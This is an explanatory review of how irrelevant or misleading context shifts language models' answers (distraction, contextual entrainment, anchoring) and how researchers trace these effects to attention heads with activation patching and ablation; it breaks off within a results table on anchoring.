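# How context changes a language model's answer to the same question, and how the cause is traced inside the model

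## What a context effect is and how its internal cause can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It builds an answer one token at a time. Everything in the prompt can affect its predictions, including the question, the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents fetched by a search tool, worked examples, and even the layout. Models sometimes ignore relevant context or let irrelevant context change their answers, contrary to what most users expect. Researchers have measured these failures in many forms, and some now try to trace them to particular parts of the network. Their methods come from mechanistic interpretability, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024)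 describes as an effort to reverse-engineer a model's computations into algorithms that people can understand.

### One question, several prompts

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how the logit of "Berlin", the correct completion of "The capital of Germany is", changes when other sentences are placed before the unfinished sentence. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns all the scores into probabilities.

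| Text placed before the question | Relation to the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | contains the answer | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | same pattern, other country | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | random word | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | irrelevant sentence | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | longer irrelevant sentence | −2.3 |
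| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | false | −2.6 |

The score of the right answer falls even though the remark about computers contains no evidence about capitals and names no other city as the answer. The fixed input is the part of the prompt whose wording stays the same, here "The capital of Germany is", and the context is everything else in the prompt.

A single logit is an awkward thing to measure, though. The function that turns logits into probabilities, softmax, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so only the gaps between logits count. Adding 1 to all of them would leave every probability where it was. The usual measure is therefore a logit difference, here written M:

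M = logit of the correct answer − logit of a rival answer

The context effect is the change in M between two prompts:

context effect = M(question with context) − M(question alone)

The size of a context effect depends on how it is measured. On a larger set of factual questions, Kukreja and colleagues found that a short unrelated statement lowered the correct token's logit by an average of 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Its lead over the strongest competing token shrank by only 0.28, because the competitors' logits fell too. A longer unrelated paragraph, of about 100 tokens, cut the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, the short statement raised both the correct token's logit and its lead. Irrelevant text lowered the right answer's score in most of the models they tested, but that drop overstates how much closer those models came to a wrong answer.

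Putting "Computers are useful." before a question introduces the subject of computers, but it also lengthens the prompt and moves every token of the question to a later position. To isolate the effect of the sentence's content, an investigator needs a matched control made of neutral filler, with exactly the same number of tokens in the same place. The content effect is then M(context and question) − M(filler and question), which excludes the effect of adding any text of that length. Kukreja and colleagues ran this check on a group of attention heads, the units that copy information from one token position to another. These heads gave less support to the correct answer when an irrelevant sentence preceded the question than when the question stood alone. Much of that shortfall disappeared when the comparison was with filler instead, and so was due to the presence of extra text, at least in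 these heads. The heads still gave extra support to words that occur in the irrelevant sentence, a tendency called contextual entrainment.

### When a context effect is an error

A context effect is not necessarily a fault. The sentence that contains the answer raises the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8, which is the kind of effect people want when they supply a model with documents. Context can also settle what a question means. The right answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi after a paragraph on the Caucasus and Atlanta after one on the American South, so a model that gave the same answer in both cases would get at least one wrong.

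Whether an answer is correct depends on what the user is asking for, which matters most when the context is false. After "The capital of Germany is Munich.", the answer "Munich" is wrong if the user wants a fact about Germany, but right if they want to know what the passage states or are writing a novel in which Munich is the capital. The prompt "The capital of Germany is" doesn't specify which the user wants, so the drop of 2.6 in the table could mean that the false statement misled the model or that the model correctly followed the context. An experimenter therefore has to define the task before scoring the answers. Irrelevant context is easier to handle because the correct answer is the same with or without it.

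### From school arithmetic to current models

The best-known early demonstration of a context effect comes from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now (24). The added sentence was about the age of Claire's father 20 years earlier. They generated 58,052 altered problems from templates like this and tested two then-current OpenAI models on a sample of 4,000.

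With a prompt that showed one worked, step-by-step solution, the model code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the variants with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved every sampled variant for only 6% of the original problems. The best of the basic prompting methods reached 18%, and 28% when its worked example also contained an irrelevant sentence. These figures are low partly because the sample held about forty variants of each problem, and a model that failed one variant in twenty at random would solve all forty only about 13% of the time. Shi and colleagues had also kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, which raises the 95% figure. But this selection cannot explain why accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the topic of the problem and 80.7% when it was not.

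The model went wrong in more than one way. In a problem about Maria, who buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, the added sentence was about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every ten months. Under one prompting method the model used the ten months and answered that Maria spends $960 a year on soap. Under another it left out the fact that a bar lasts two months and answered $96 instead of $48, without using the number ten. An instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the majority answer of 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

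Those models are long obsolete, but Kukreja and colleagues reran the same kind of problem on newer open models. They scored only the first token of the answer, and accuracy fell from 57.8% to 40.8% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 90.0% to 84.0% in Qwen2.5-72B. For stronger commercial models, the most informative measurement comes from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), which placed 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of letters) before questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times with such text and 20 times without it.

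Zhang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and its overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of the four tests. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others in that figure, so they also computed the change for each question and averaged the absolute values. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points, but accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 2.4 points in one direction or the other. The worst-hit tenth of the questions lost 10 points. That tenth lost 26.2 points for the slightly older GPT-5.4, and 53.2 points for Mistral-Large-3 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

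These figures exclude sampling noise, which makes up about half of the raw value for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. The remaining effect looks real because it is reproducible. When Zhang and colleagues split the trials for one model into halves, the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions correlated at 0.73 on average. The correlation between different models was 0.00, so each model has its own set of fragile questions, and it is hard to tell from a question's wording whether it is one of them. Some reasoning before the answer helps a good deal. Even a low reasoning setting sharply reduced the instability of GPT-5.4, though badly affected questions remained at the highest setting. As few as ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect.

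If the fragile questions differ from model to model, the explanation has to come at least partly from inside each model.

### How a transformer carries context

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it:

state after the layer = state before + attention output + MLP output

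Researchers call this vector the residual stream because every layer adds its output to it. Each token position has its own residual stream.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head computes weights over token positions, which determine where it reads from. Separately, it transforms the vectors at those positions, which determines what it copies, and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream at the current position. One head may copy the identity of an earlier word, while another copies information about that word's role in the sentence. The other component of a layer, the MLP, works on one position at a time. At the position of "Germany", for instance, MLPs add information associated with the country. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to produce one logit for each token in its vocabulary,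 and softmax converts these logits into probabilities.

Attention heads can read only from the current position and earlier ones, so the order of the text matters. In "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is", a head at "Germany" can copy information from "Computers". The question's tokens then have different internal states than when the question stands alone. Text after the question can't change those states and can affect only later positions, including the last one, where the model produces its answer.

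Kukreja and colleagues tested irrelevant text both before and after the question. The correct answer's logit fell by about the same amount in both cases, within measurement uncertainty. The drop therefore doesn't require altered states at the question's tokens. It can arise late, when the final position gathers information from the rest of the prompt.

### Activation patching

The simplest way to look for the cause is to measure which parts of the input the model's attention heads attend to. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared right and wrong answers from a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on arithmetic problems with misleading text added, and found that strong attention to the added text was far more common when the answer was wrong. This correlation suggests that attention to the added text may have caused the errors, but a model already failing at the problem may instead have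 spread its attention more widely. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing something inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes.

Activation patching tests for an internal cause by copying an internal value from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as a three-run procedure. In this example, M is the logit of "Berlin" minus the logit of "Munich", and the numbers are invented.

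1. **Clean run.** The model receives the question after some neutral filler. M is 3.0. The investigator saves the output of every attention head.
2. **Distracted run.** The model receives the same question after an irrelevant sentence with as many tokens as the filler. M is 0.5.
3. **Patched run.** The model receives the distracted prompt again, but at the last position the investigator overwrites the output of one head with the value saved from the clean run. All later layers then compute as usual. M is 2.5.

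If "Berlin" and "Munich" were the only candidates, the probability of "Berlin" would be 1/(1 + e^−M), which gives about 95% in the clean run, 62% in the distracted run and 92% after the patch. The recovered share is the part of the lost logit difference that the patch brings back:

recovered share = (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8

The investigator would repeat the third run for each head and look for heads with large shares. Equal token length also matters here because a value saved at, for example, the twelfth position of one prompt should go to the position that plays the same role in the other.

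If the investigator had used probabilities instead of logit differences, the same patch would have scored 0.91. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more because the residual stream is a sum. A component that adds to it shifts the logits by a roughly fixed amount, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting point. According to them, raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The logit difference can still mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a repair. This is a reason to check both logits separately.

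A recovered share of 0.8 also doesn't mean that one head caused 80% of the effect. Another head might score 0.7 in the same experiment, because shares from separate patches need not add up to 1. The restored value also depends on the clean run's computation in all earlier layers, so the head may only pass on a difference that arose there. And the share becomes meaningless when there is little to recover. In one experiment by Kukreja and colleagues, the short irrelevant statement reduced the correct answer's lead in Mistral-7B by only 0.11, and the recovered share was 168%, with a confidence interval from −388% to 988%.

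They restored the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the layers, at the last position only, to their values from the bare question. Where the gap was large enough, this recovered between 41% and 90% of the drop in the correct answer's logit in four of five models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it did nothing for the drop caused by a long paragraph. But in the same four models, it also removed between 45% and 87% of the benefit when the added sentence contained the answer. These head outputs therefore carry the effect of context in general, whether useful or useless, rather than the effect of distraction specifically.

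Patching can also show what kind of information a place in the model holds. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) gave models short stories, each with a question, and copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another with a different story and question. In Pythia-2.8b, a patch before layer 13 changed nothing, and a patch after layer 27 made the model give the first prompt's answer. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. For example, if the first prompt asked for the city and the second story said Bob was in Paris, the model answered "Paris". This suggests that at that depth the last position already holds information about what is being asked, but not yet the answer. The pattern appeared in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, across 18 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

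Patching every part of a large model one at a time is slow, so edge attribution patching estimates the effects of many patches at once. Attribution graphs show a whole chain of internal causes for one prompt.

### Ablation, and why it can mislead

Ablation is related to patching but less precise. The investigator removes a part's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, and sees what the model can no longer do. In the invented example, the investigator would set the suspect head's output to zero during the distracted run and check whether M rises from 0.5.

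But ablation removes everything the head contributes, including information unrelated to the irrelevant sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's internal values reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location. Ablation can disturb all of this, whereas patching in values from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Zero is also an arbitrary value that the later layers may never have received in training, so performance could drop just because the input is unusual. Replacing the head's output with an average is less disruptive, but the average can also be an unusual input.

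A subtler difficulty is that later layers may compensate for a missing head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found such compensation in several model families on text like that used in training, whereas earlier studies had looked for it only in narrow sets of test sentences. It was rarely complete, and for the same head it varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, so that the model did better without the head.

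Part of the compensation for a removed head comes from the way a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a head that was pushing in the same direction as everything else makes the vector shorter. The rescaling then magnifies what is left, so the correct logit partly recovers even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of the compensation. Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and have less to cancel once the head is gone.

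A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does not matter. Patching has the same problem. Rushing and Nanda removed heads by overwriting their outputs with values from unrelated text, which is a form of patching from a corrupted run into a clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend thinking carefully about the direction of patching. Copying clean values into a distracted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying distracted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can supply "Berlin" alone, breaking one changes nothing, so each looks dispensable, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, breaking either one does damage, but restoring only one has no effect.

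## A word in the prompt that the model is then more likely to repeat

Once a token has appeared in the prompt, a language model gives it a higher logit as the next token, whether or not it is relevant to the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do* and found it in every model they tested. They also searched for the attention heads responsible. Later studies reached different conclusions from theirs about how general those heads are, and the difference depends a good deal on the search method.

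### Four kinds of context

Niu and colleagues used LRE, a dataset that groups facts by relation, such as a country and its capital or a fruit and its colour. They placed different contexts before a question and recorded two logits, one for the right answer and one for a word from the context. The examples below use the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and the right answer is "orange". The logits are averaged over all relations for Llama-3.1-8B, first for the question alone and then with the context.

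| Context | Example | Logit of the word from the context | Logit of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related: a true fact of the same kind | "On the inside, bananas are white." | 8.94 → 13.02 | 16.72 → 17.47 |
| Irrelevant: a true fact of another kind | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 3.05 → 7.96 | 16.68 → 15.45 |
| Random: one word drawn from a corpus | "Promotion" | 3.19 → 7.19 | 16.69 → 15.52 |

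The word from the context also became more likely in the other four models: GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Such words typically start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context multiplies it by 10 to 100. In the irrelevant condition, for example, the average probability rose from 0.008% to 0.25%.

A word with a probability of 0.25% is still very unlikely to be the model's answer. Entrainment matters more when the word was already a plausible answer. On questions about the inside colour of fruit, a related context cut the right colour's average lead over the distracting colour from 2.43 to 0.99. If those were the only two candidates, the odds of the right colour would fall from about 11:1 to less than 3:1.

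Related contexts also raised the logit of the right answer, and they helped most where the question was ambiguous. Llama-3.1-8B tends to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but after a sentence about Russian in Russia it tends to say "Spanish". Across the country-language relation, a related context raised the probability of the right answer from 23% to 56%. An irrelevant fact raised it just as much, while a random word lowered it to 18%. So mentioning another language probably wasn't what helped. Any plain statement of fact may have been enough to make a factual continuation more likely than a poetic one.

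Niu and colleagues also tried counterfactual contexts, false statements of the same kind as the question, and found that they had a consistently stronger effect than true ones. For example, putting "Japan is in Africa" before a question about Greece's location raises the score of "Africa" more than putting "Japan is in Asia" there raises the score of "Asia". The false statement is about Japan, so it does not contradict the right answer about Greece. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment is mechanical, since it occurs even with random words, but that the meaning of the context affects its size. They did not establish why false statements have a stronger effect than true ones.

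### Copying with and without a cue

Induction heads, an already known kind of attention head that copies from the prompt, continue repeated sequences. If a prompt contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head at the second A attends to the earlier B and raises its logit. This works even for nonsense. After a prompt has contained "Category 40 ids node struction", a model that reaches "Category 40 ids node" again predicts "struction". An induction head needs this repeated beginning to find the token to copy.

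Entrainment doesn't require the question to repeat the token that came before the word in the context. When the context is the single word "Promotion", no token comes before it, yet words of this kind gain 4 logits on average. The full-sentence contexts are weaker evidence for this. In the mango example, "are" comes just before both "white" and the blank, so induction may account for some of the rise.

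Kukreja and colleagues tested the distinction between entrainment and induction inside five models. In each model, they selected ten heads that strongly copy whatever token they read, and tested them on prompts of the form A B … A. They then replaced the first A with a different token, which removes the cue but leaves B in the same position. The copying heads kept between 7% and 26% of their direct contribution to B's logit, while a comparison group of induction heads kept at most 4%. The same head can therefore copy with or without the cue, though most of the copying depends on it. Entrainment and induction look like two behaviours with partly shared mechanisms, a weaker separation than Niu and colleagues draw.

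### Searching for a set of heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. To find the heads that cause entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave each one a switch that either leaves its output unchanged or sets it to zero, a form of ablation. The switches have 2^1024 possible combinations, too many to test, and testing heads one at a time would miss those that can replace one another.

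The solution is differentiable masking. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces an error. This does not work directly on a switch, because there is nothing between on and off. So each switch has an adjustable number behind it that controls how likely the head is to be off. One training step goes as follows:

1. For each head, the program combines this number with random noise to get a value between 0 and 1, and rounds it to on or off.
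2. The model runs on some prompts with the chosen heads off.
3. The program computes a loss and adjusts the 1,024 numbers to reduce it. For this calculation only, it uses the values from before the rounding.

The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. In simplified form, the loss is

loss = (logit of distracting answer − logit of right answer) + λ × (average probability that a head is off)

The first part falls as the right answer's lead grows. The second part, weighted by λ, discourages switching off many heads. Niu and colleagues ran the search separately for each relation and held out a tenth of the data for the final test.

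This loss doesn't measure how the model behaves without the context. It falls whenever removing a head favors the right answer over the distracting one, even if that head plays no part in copying. The search can therefore select other heads as well as entrainment heads, and nothing in the loss makes it stop once the distraction is undone.

### Thirty-six heads for capital cities

For the country-capital relation, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. In one example, the context was the false statement "The capital city of Germany is Moscow." and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the second and fourth most likely continuations, 0.86 and 2.00 logits behind "Abu", the first piece of "Abuja". With the 36 heads turned off, "Berlin" and "Moscow" dropped to 53rd and 68th place, more than 7.5 logits behind.

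"Berlin" doesn't occur in that prompt, so its high rank must come from an association with Germany or with capitals in general. Switching off the heads reduced that effect too. This fits a result from Kukreja and colleagues. The copying heads they studied gave words associated with the copied token slightly more support than copying that token alone would produce.

The averages for the whole country-capital test set are more informative than one example:

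| Condition | Logit of right capital | Logit of distracting capital | Difference | Average rank of distracting capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 | 1,756.7 |
| With context | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 | 37.5 |
| Question alone, 36 heads off | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 | 1,707.3 |
| With context, 36 heads off | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 | 1,289.6 |

In the intact model, the context raises the distracting capital's logit by 4.24. With the heads off, the increase is only 0.14, so by this measure entrainment almost disappears. But the right capital has an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions. In this test set, the context narrowed the right answer's lead but did not produce wrong answers, so the ablation had no errors to correct.

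The logit difference also ends up too high, at 13.20. Full repair would return it to 10.76, its value without the context. The recovered share, calculated as for activation patching, is (13.20 − 7.69) / (10.76 − 7.69), or about 1.8. A value above 1, called over-recovery, means that the ablation does more than undo the distraction.

The table shows that 0.86 of the extra 2.44, about a third, is there even when the model sees the question alone, so the 36 heads must somehow favour other capitals over the right one in ordinary prompts too. The remaining 1.58 comes from the context. An example of a country and its capital raises the right answer's logit by 1.17 in the intact model and by 1.72 with the heads off, probably because it makes clear what kind of answer the question calls for. Once the copying is gone, the distractor's gain no longer outweighs this benefit, so the context now helps.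 Niu and colleagues describe the ablated model's output as similar to its output without context. That is roughly true of the distracting capital's logit, but the context still raises the right answer's logit.

Switching off the 36 heads did little damage to performance on other tasks. Niu and colleagues tested the model on two-digit addition, and on spelling correction and translation with a few examples in the prompt. The share of cases in which the right answer was among the model's top three predictions fell by at most 3 percentage points. Learning from examples requires using context, so these heads can't be essential to using context in general.

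The entrainment heads also seem to explain only one side of distraction, why the repeated word becomes more likely. Kukreja and colleagues ranked the heads that attend to irrelevant text and then give the right answer less support. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 was among the 36 entrainment heads. That is weak evidence by itself, since chance alone would give an average overlap of only 0.7 heads. But 17 of the 20 are in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36. In four models, Kukreja and colleagues then blocked about ten such heads from reading the context at the final position, which recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, averaged over four arithmetic and reading tasks. A method that targets only the repeated word could miss the loss of support for the right answer.

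### Does each relation have its own heads?

Niu and colleagues searched for entrainment heads in 15 relations and found a different set for each, from 30 heads for countries and languages to 110 for products and companies. They concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation or task. This would mean that a head has no fixed role across the whole model, contrary to earlier work that sorted heads into memory heads and context heads.

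Their own checks weaken this conclusion. When they repeated the country-capital search five times, they found between 60 and 96 heads, not 36. Any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of their combined heads. That overlap is far above the 3% to 5% expected by chance. But because searches on the same relation differ this much, finding different heads for different relations is weak evidence that the relations use different heads.

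Turning off the 36 country-capital heads also reduced entrainment in all 14 other relations. For a country's largest city, it raised the right answer's lead from 8.68 to 13.27, almost as much as turning off that relation's own heads (13.35). For the inside colour of fruit, it raised the lead from 0.97 to 4.59, compared with 11.16 for that relation's own heads. The fruit-colour comparison is uneven, however, because the search selected 56 heads for that relation.

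Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, ran a similar search in Llama-3.1-8B on 19 types of relation, taking the 80 highest-ranked heads each time so that they compared sets of equal size. The relations fell into four families: associations such as country and capital, attributes such as colour, parts and wholes, and categories such as "a sparrow is a kind of bird". Every context was a true fact about another subject. They analysed only the 1,722 of 2,280 prompts where the model favoured the right answer without the context and the context cut that answer's lead by at least 0.5.

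A set of heads found on one relation also helped on others, which suggests that relations don't each have separate heads. The set raised the right answer's lead by 4.72 logits on the same relation, 3.16 on others in the same family and 2.80 on relations from a different family, so more than half of the benefit carried over even between unrelated kinds of fact. Randomly chosen heads slightly reduced the lead.

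Zheng and Shi also ran the search on a mixture of all 19 relations, which gave them a shared set. They report the recovered share under the name normalised recovery, so 1 means full repair:

| 80 heads switched off | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on the mixture of all relations | 1.464 |
| Found on the tested relation itself | 1.404 |
| Found on the tested relation's family | 1.306 |
| Found on the family, without the shared heads | 0.959 |
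| Heads that single-relation searches rarely found | 0.082 |

The shared heads do slightly better than heads chosen for the relation being tested. On average, a single-relation set contains about 33 of the 80 shared heads, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 appear in at least one single-relation set, but this is weaker evidence because nineteen random sets of 80 would include about 63 of them. The main results also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

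Over-recovery complicates these figures too. Recovery was 0.207 with 20 shared heads off, 0.724 with 40, and 1.464 with 80. Because it doesn't level off at 1, there is no natural point at which the search has found all the entrainment heads and nothing else. As a check on 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi replaced the shared heads' outputs at the final position with those from the prompt without the distracting fact, instead of setting them to zero. This patch recovered 60.4% of the lost lead. The comparison isn't exact, because the ablation acted at every position. Still, it suggests that much of the 1.464 comes from removing what these heads do in any prompt, and that the patch is better evidence that they carry the distraction itself.

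Some specialisation remains, since a set works best on the relation it came from. Turning off a specialised set may also make the model worse at recalling facts. On questions without any distracting context, the intact model had the right answer among its top three predictions 82.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% with the shared heads off and 72.2% with the country-capital set off. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs to recall facts. However, turning off the shared heads did hurt performance in a test of learning from examples in the prompt, where the share of right answers among the top ten fell from 66.9% to 61.0%.

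The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Niu and colleagues had already noticed some transfer between relations. Zheng and Shi's evidence is stronger, because they fixed the number of heads and tested many more pairs of relations. It favours a core set of heads shared across relations, plus others that matter more for particular ones.

### From words to whole sentences

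Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model is also more likely to repeat an entire sentence from its prompt. They used 26 open models from seven families (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Mistral, Gemma-2, Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3), with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "Paris is part of France." followed by "Which country is Tokyo in?" They measured the probability of the model replying "Paris is part of France." with and without that sentence in the context.

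The measure is the average log probability of the sentence's tokens. In six models that Liu and Chu examined more closely, the context raised it by an average of 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. This increase reflects both entrainment and the copying done by induction heads. The model is scored on the word "France" after receiving "Paris is part of" as the beginning of its own reply. The same words came before "France" in the context, and induction heads use exactly this cue to copy.

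Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely, which shows whether context leads to actual errors. After a true statement about another subject, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% for the instruction-tuned version. After false statements, accuracy was lower still, at 22.4% for the base version and 55.3% for the instruction-tuned version. These false statements were about the subject of the question, as in "Tokyo is part of France," unlike those used by Niu and colleagues. A model that answers "France" may therefore be using the context as a source of information, not just repeating a word.

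Liu and Chu's search for heads had two safeguards against over-recovery. The pressure to change the model fades once it prefers its normal answer over the word from the context sentence, and the loss includes a penalty for changing the model's predictions when there is no context. With a separate set of heads for each relation, entrainment fell from 2.02 to 0.05, though it became slightly negative in several models. Liu and Chu then took the heads that appeared in the sets for at least 8 of the 16 relations, which made up 2% to 4% of all heads. Switching these off reduced entrainment to 1.11. Accuracy on questions without context fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the separate sets. This supports the idea of a shared core, but here the shared heads account for only about half of the effect.

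As models get larger, entrainment weakens in some contexts and strengthens in others. In Liu and Chu's tests with opinion statements, sentence-level entrainment fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 3.35 in the one with 32 billion. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured single words in Cerebras-GPT, an older family of models. Between 111 million and 13 billion parameters, the logit gain of a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97, while that of a false answer shrank from 9.69 to 2.30. The same two trends appeared in the Pythia models.

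Kukreja, Sah and colleagues suggest that larger models copy more strongly but are also better at rejecting statements that conflict with what they have learned. A random word contains no claim to reject, so only the stronger copying shows. Both studies used false statements about the subject of the question, but Liu and Chu found that entrainment to them rose slightly with model size. The difference may come from the newer models or from scoring whole sentences. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues measured only outputs, so there is no evidence yet from inside the models that copying and rejection are two processes that grow at different rates.

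## An irrelevant number that shifts an estimate

A number in a prompt can do more than make the model likelier to repeat it. The model's estimate of some quantity may move towards the number without matching it, even when the number has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the number an anchor. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in people in 1974, and the usual measure is the anchoring index:

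anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose people see either 15 or 49 before estimating how many days something takes, and their median estimates are 22 and 39. The index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, which is 17/34, or 0.5. This is typical of people. The index is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if the estimates are as far apart as the anchors.

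### How strongly models anchor

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put unrelated statements such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." before questions such as how much a pelican weighs. They counted a question as anchored if the answers changed significantly and by more than 20% on average. The share of anchored questions was 61.1% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 29.0% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, 12.8% for GPT-4o and 5.0% for a large Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers. The criterion counts changes in either direction, so a question can count as anchored even if the answers moved away from the number.

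The stronger models had higher rates when the number came in a question, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. GPT-4o reached 36.7% and the Qwen3 model 33.3%. But someone who hears that question could reasonably guess that the true number is near 2,500, so not all of this is error.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models on factual questions. The anchors were the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5, but the prompt attributed them to a random-number generator. On a logarithmic version of the index, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, so its answers followed the anchors almost completely. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average scores. However, Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for GPT-6.1 Sol because it could already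 answer so many of the pilot questions.

An anchor has little effect when the model can recall the answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The second result may not be a bias, because when the quantity is invented, the anchor is the only information in the prompt. Questions of judgement are a better test, because the model has no answer to recall and the anchor can still be clearly irrelevant. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) added the total of two dice to an otherwise identical shoplifting case, and the average sentence implied by the answers of Jev, an AI decision model, changed with the total.

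### A test with nine options

None of these results shows how the number reaches the answer. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced its path in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the base version of each model and the version further trained to follow instructions. They took 100 estimation questions from a public collection of human anchoring experiments. In one question, the true answer is 27 days, the low anchor is 15 and the high anchor is 49.

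Each question followed an irrelevant sentence that mentioned a slot machine and one of the two anchors. The matched control replaced the anchor with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens. Nine options, labelled A to I, followed the question and included the true value, both anchors and values in between. The options were the same in all versions, and the model had to reply with only a letter. Because models can favour certain letters or positions, Owusu and colleagues averaged the behavioural results over 20 random orders of the options. For the tracing, they used four orders, which gave 400 pairs of prompts for each anchor.

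Contextual entrainment, the simplest explanation, cannot account for the shift. It would make "49" a more likely next token, but the model answers with a letter, and the same nine letters appear in the control prompt. The model has to connect the number in the slot-machine sentence with an option, and that option with its letter.

The measure is the logit difference between two of those letters:

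m = logit of the correct option's letter − logit of the anchor option's letter

The context effect is m with the anchor minus m with the Xs, and a negative value means the anchor option has gained relative to the correct one. Owusu and colleagues also computed the expected value of the answer, the sum of the nine values weighted by their probabilities, and divided its shift by the range of the options. In the example the range is 34 days, so a shift of 0.134 would be an increase of about 4.6 days.

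| Model | Change in m, low / high anchor | Shift in expected value, low / high anchor | Correlation between the two, low / high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −1.28 / −2.29 | −0.112 / +0.134 | 0.47 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −3.69 / −7.10 | −0.141 / +0.202 | 0.29 / 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.12 / −0.31 | −0.035 / +0.042 | 0.33 / 0.75 |
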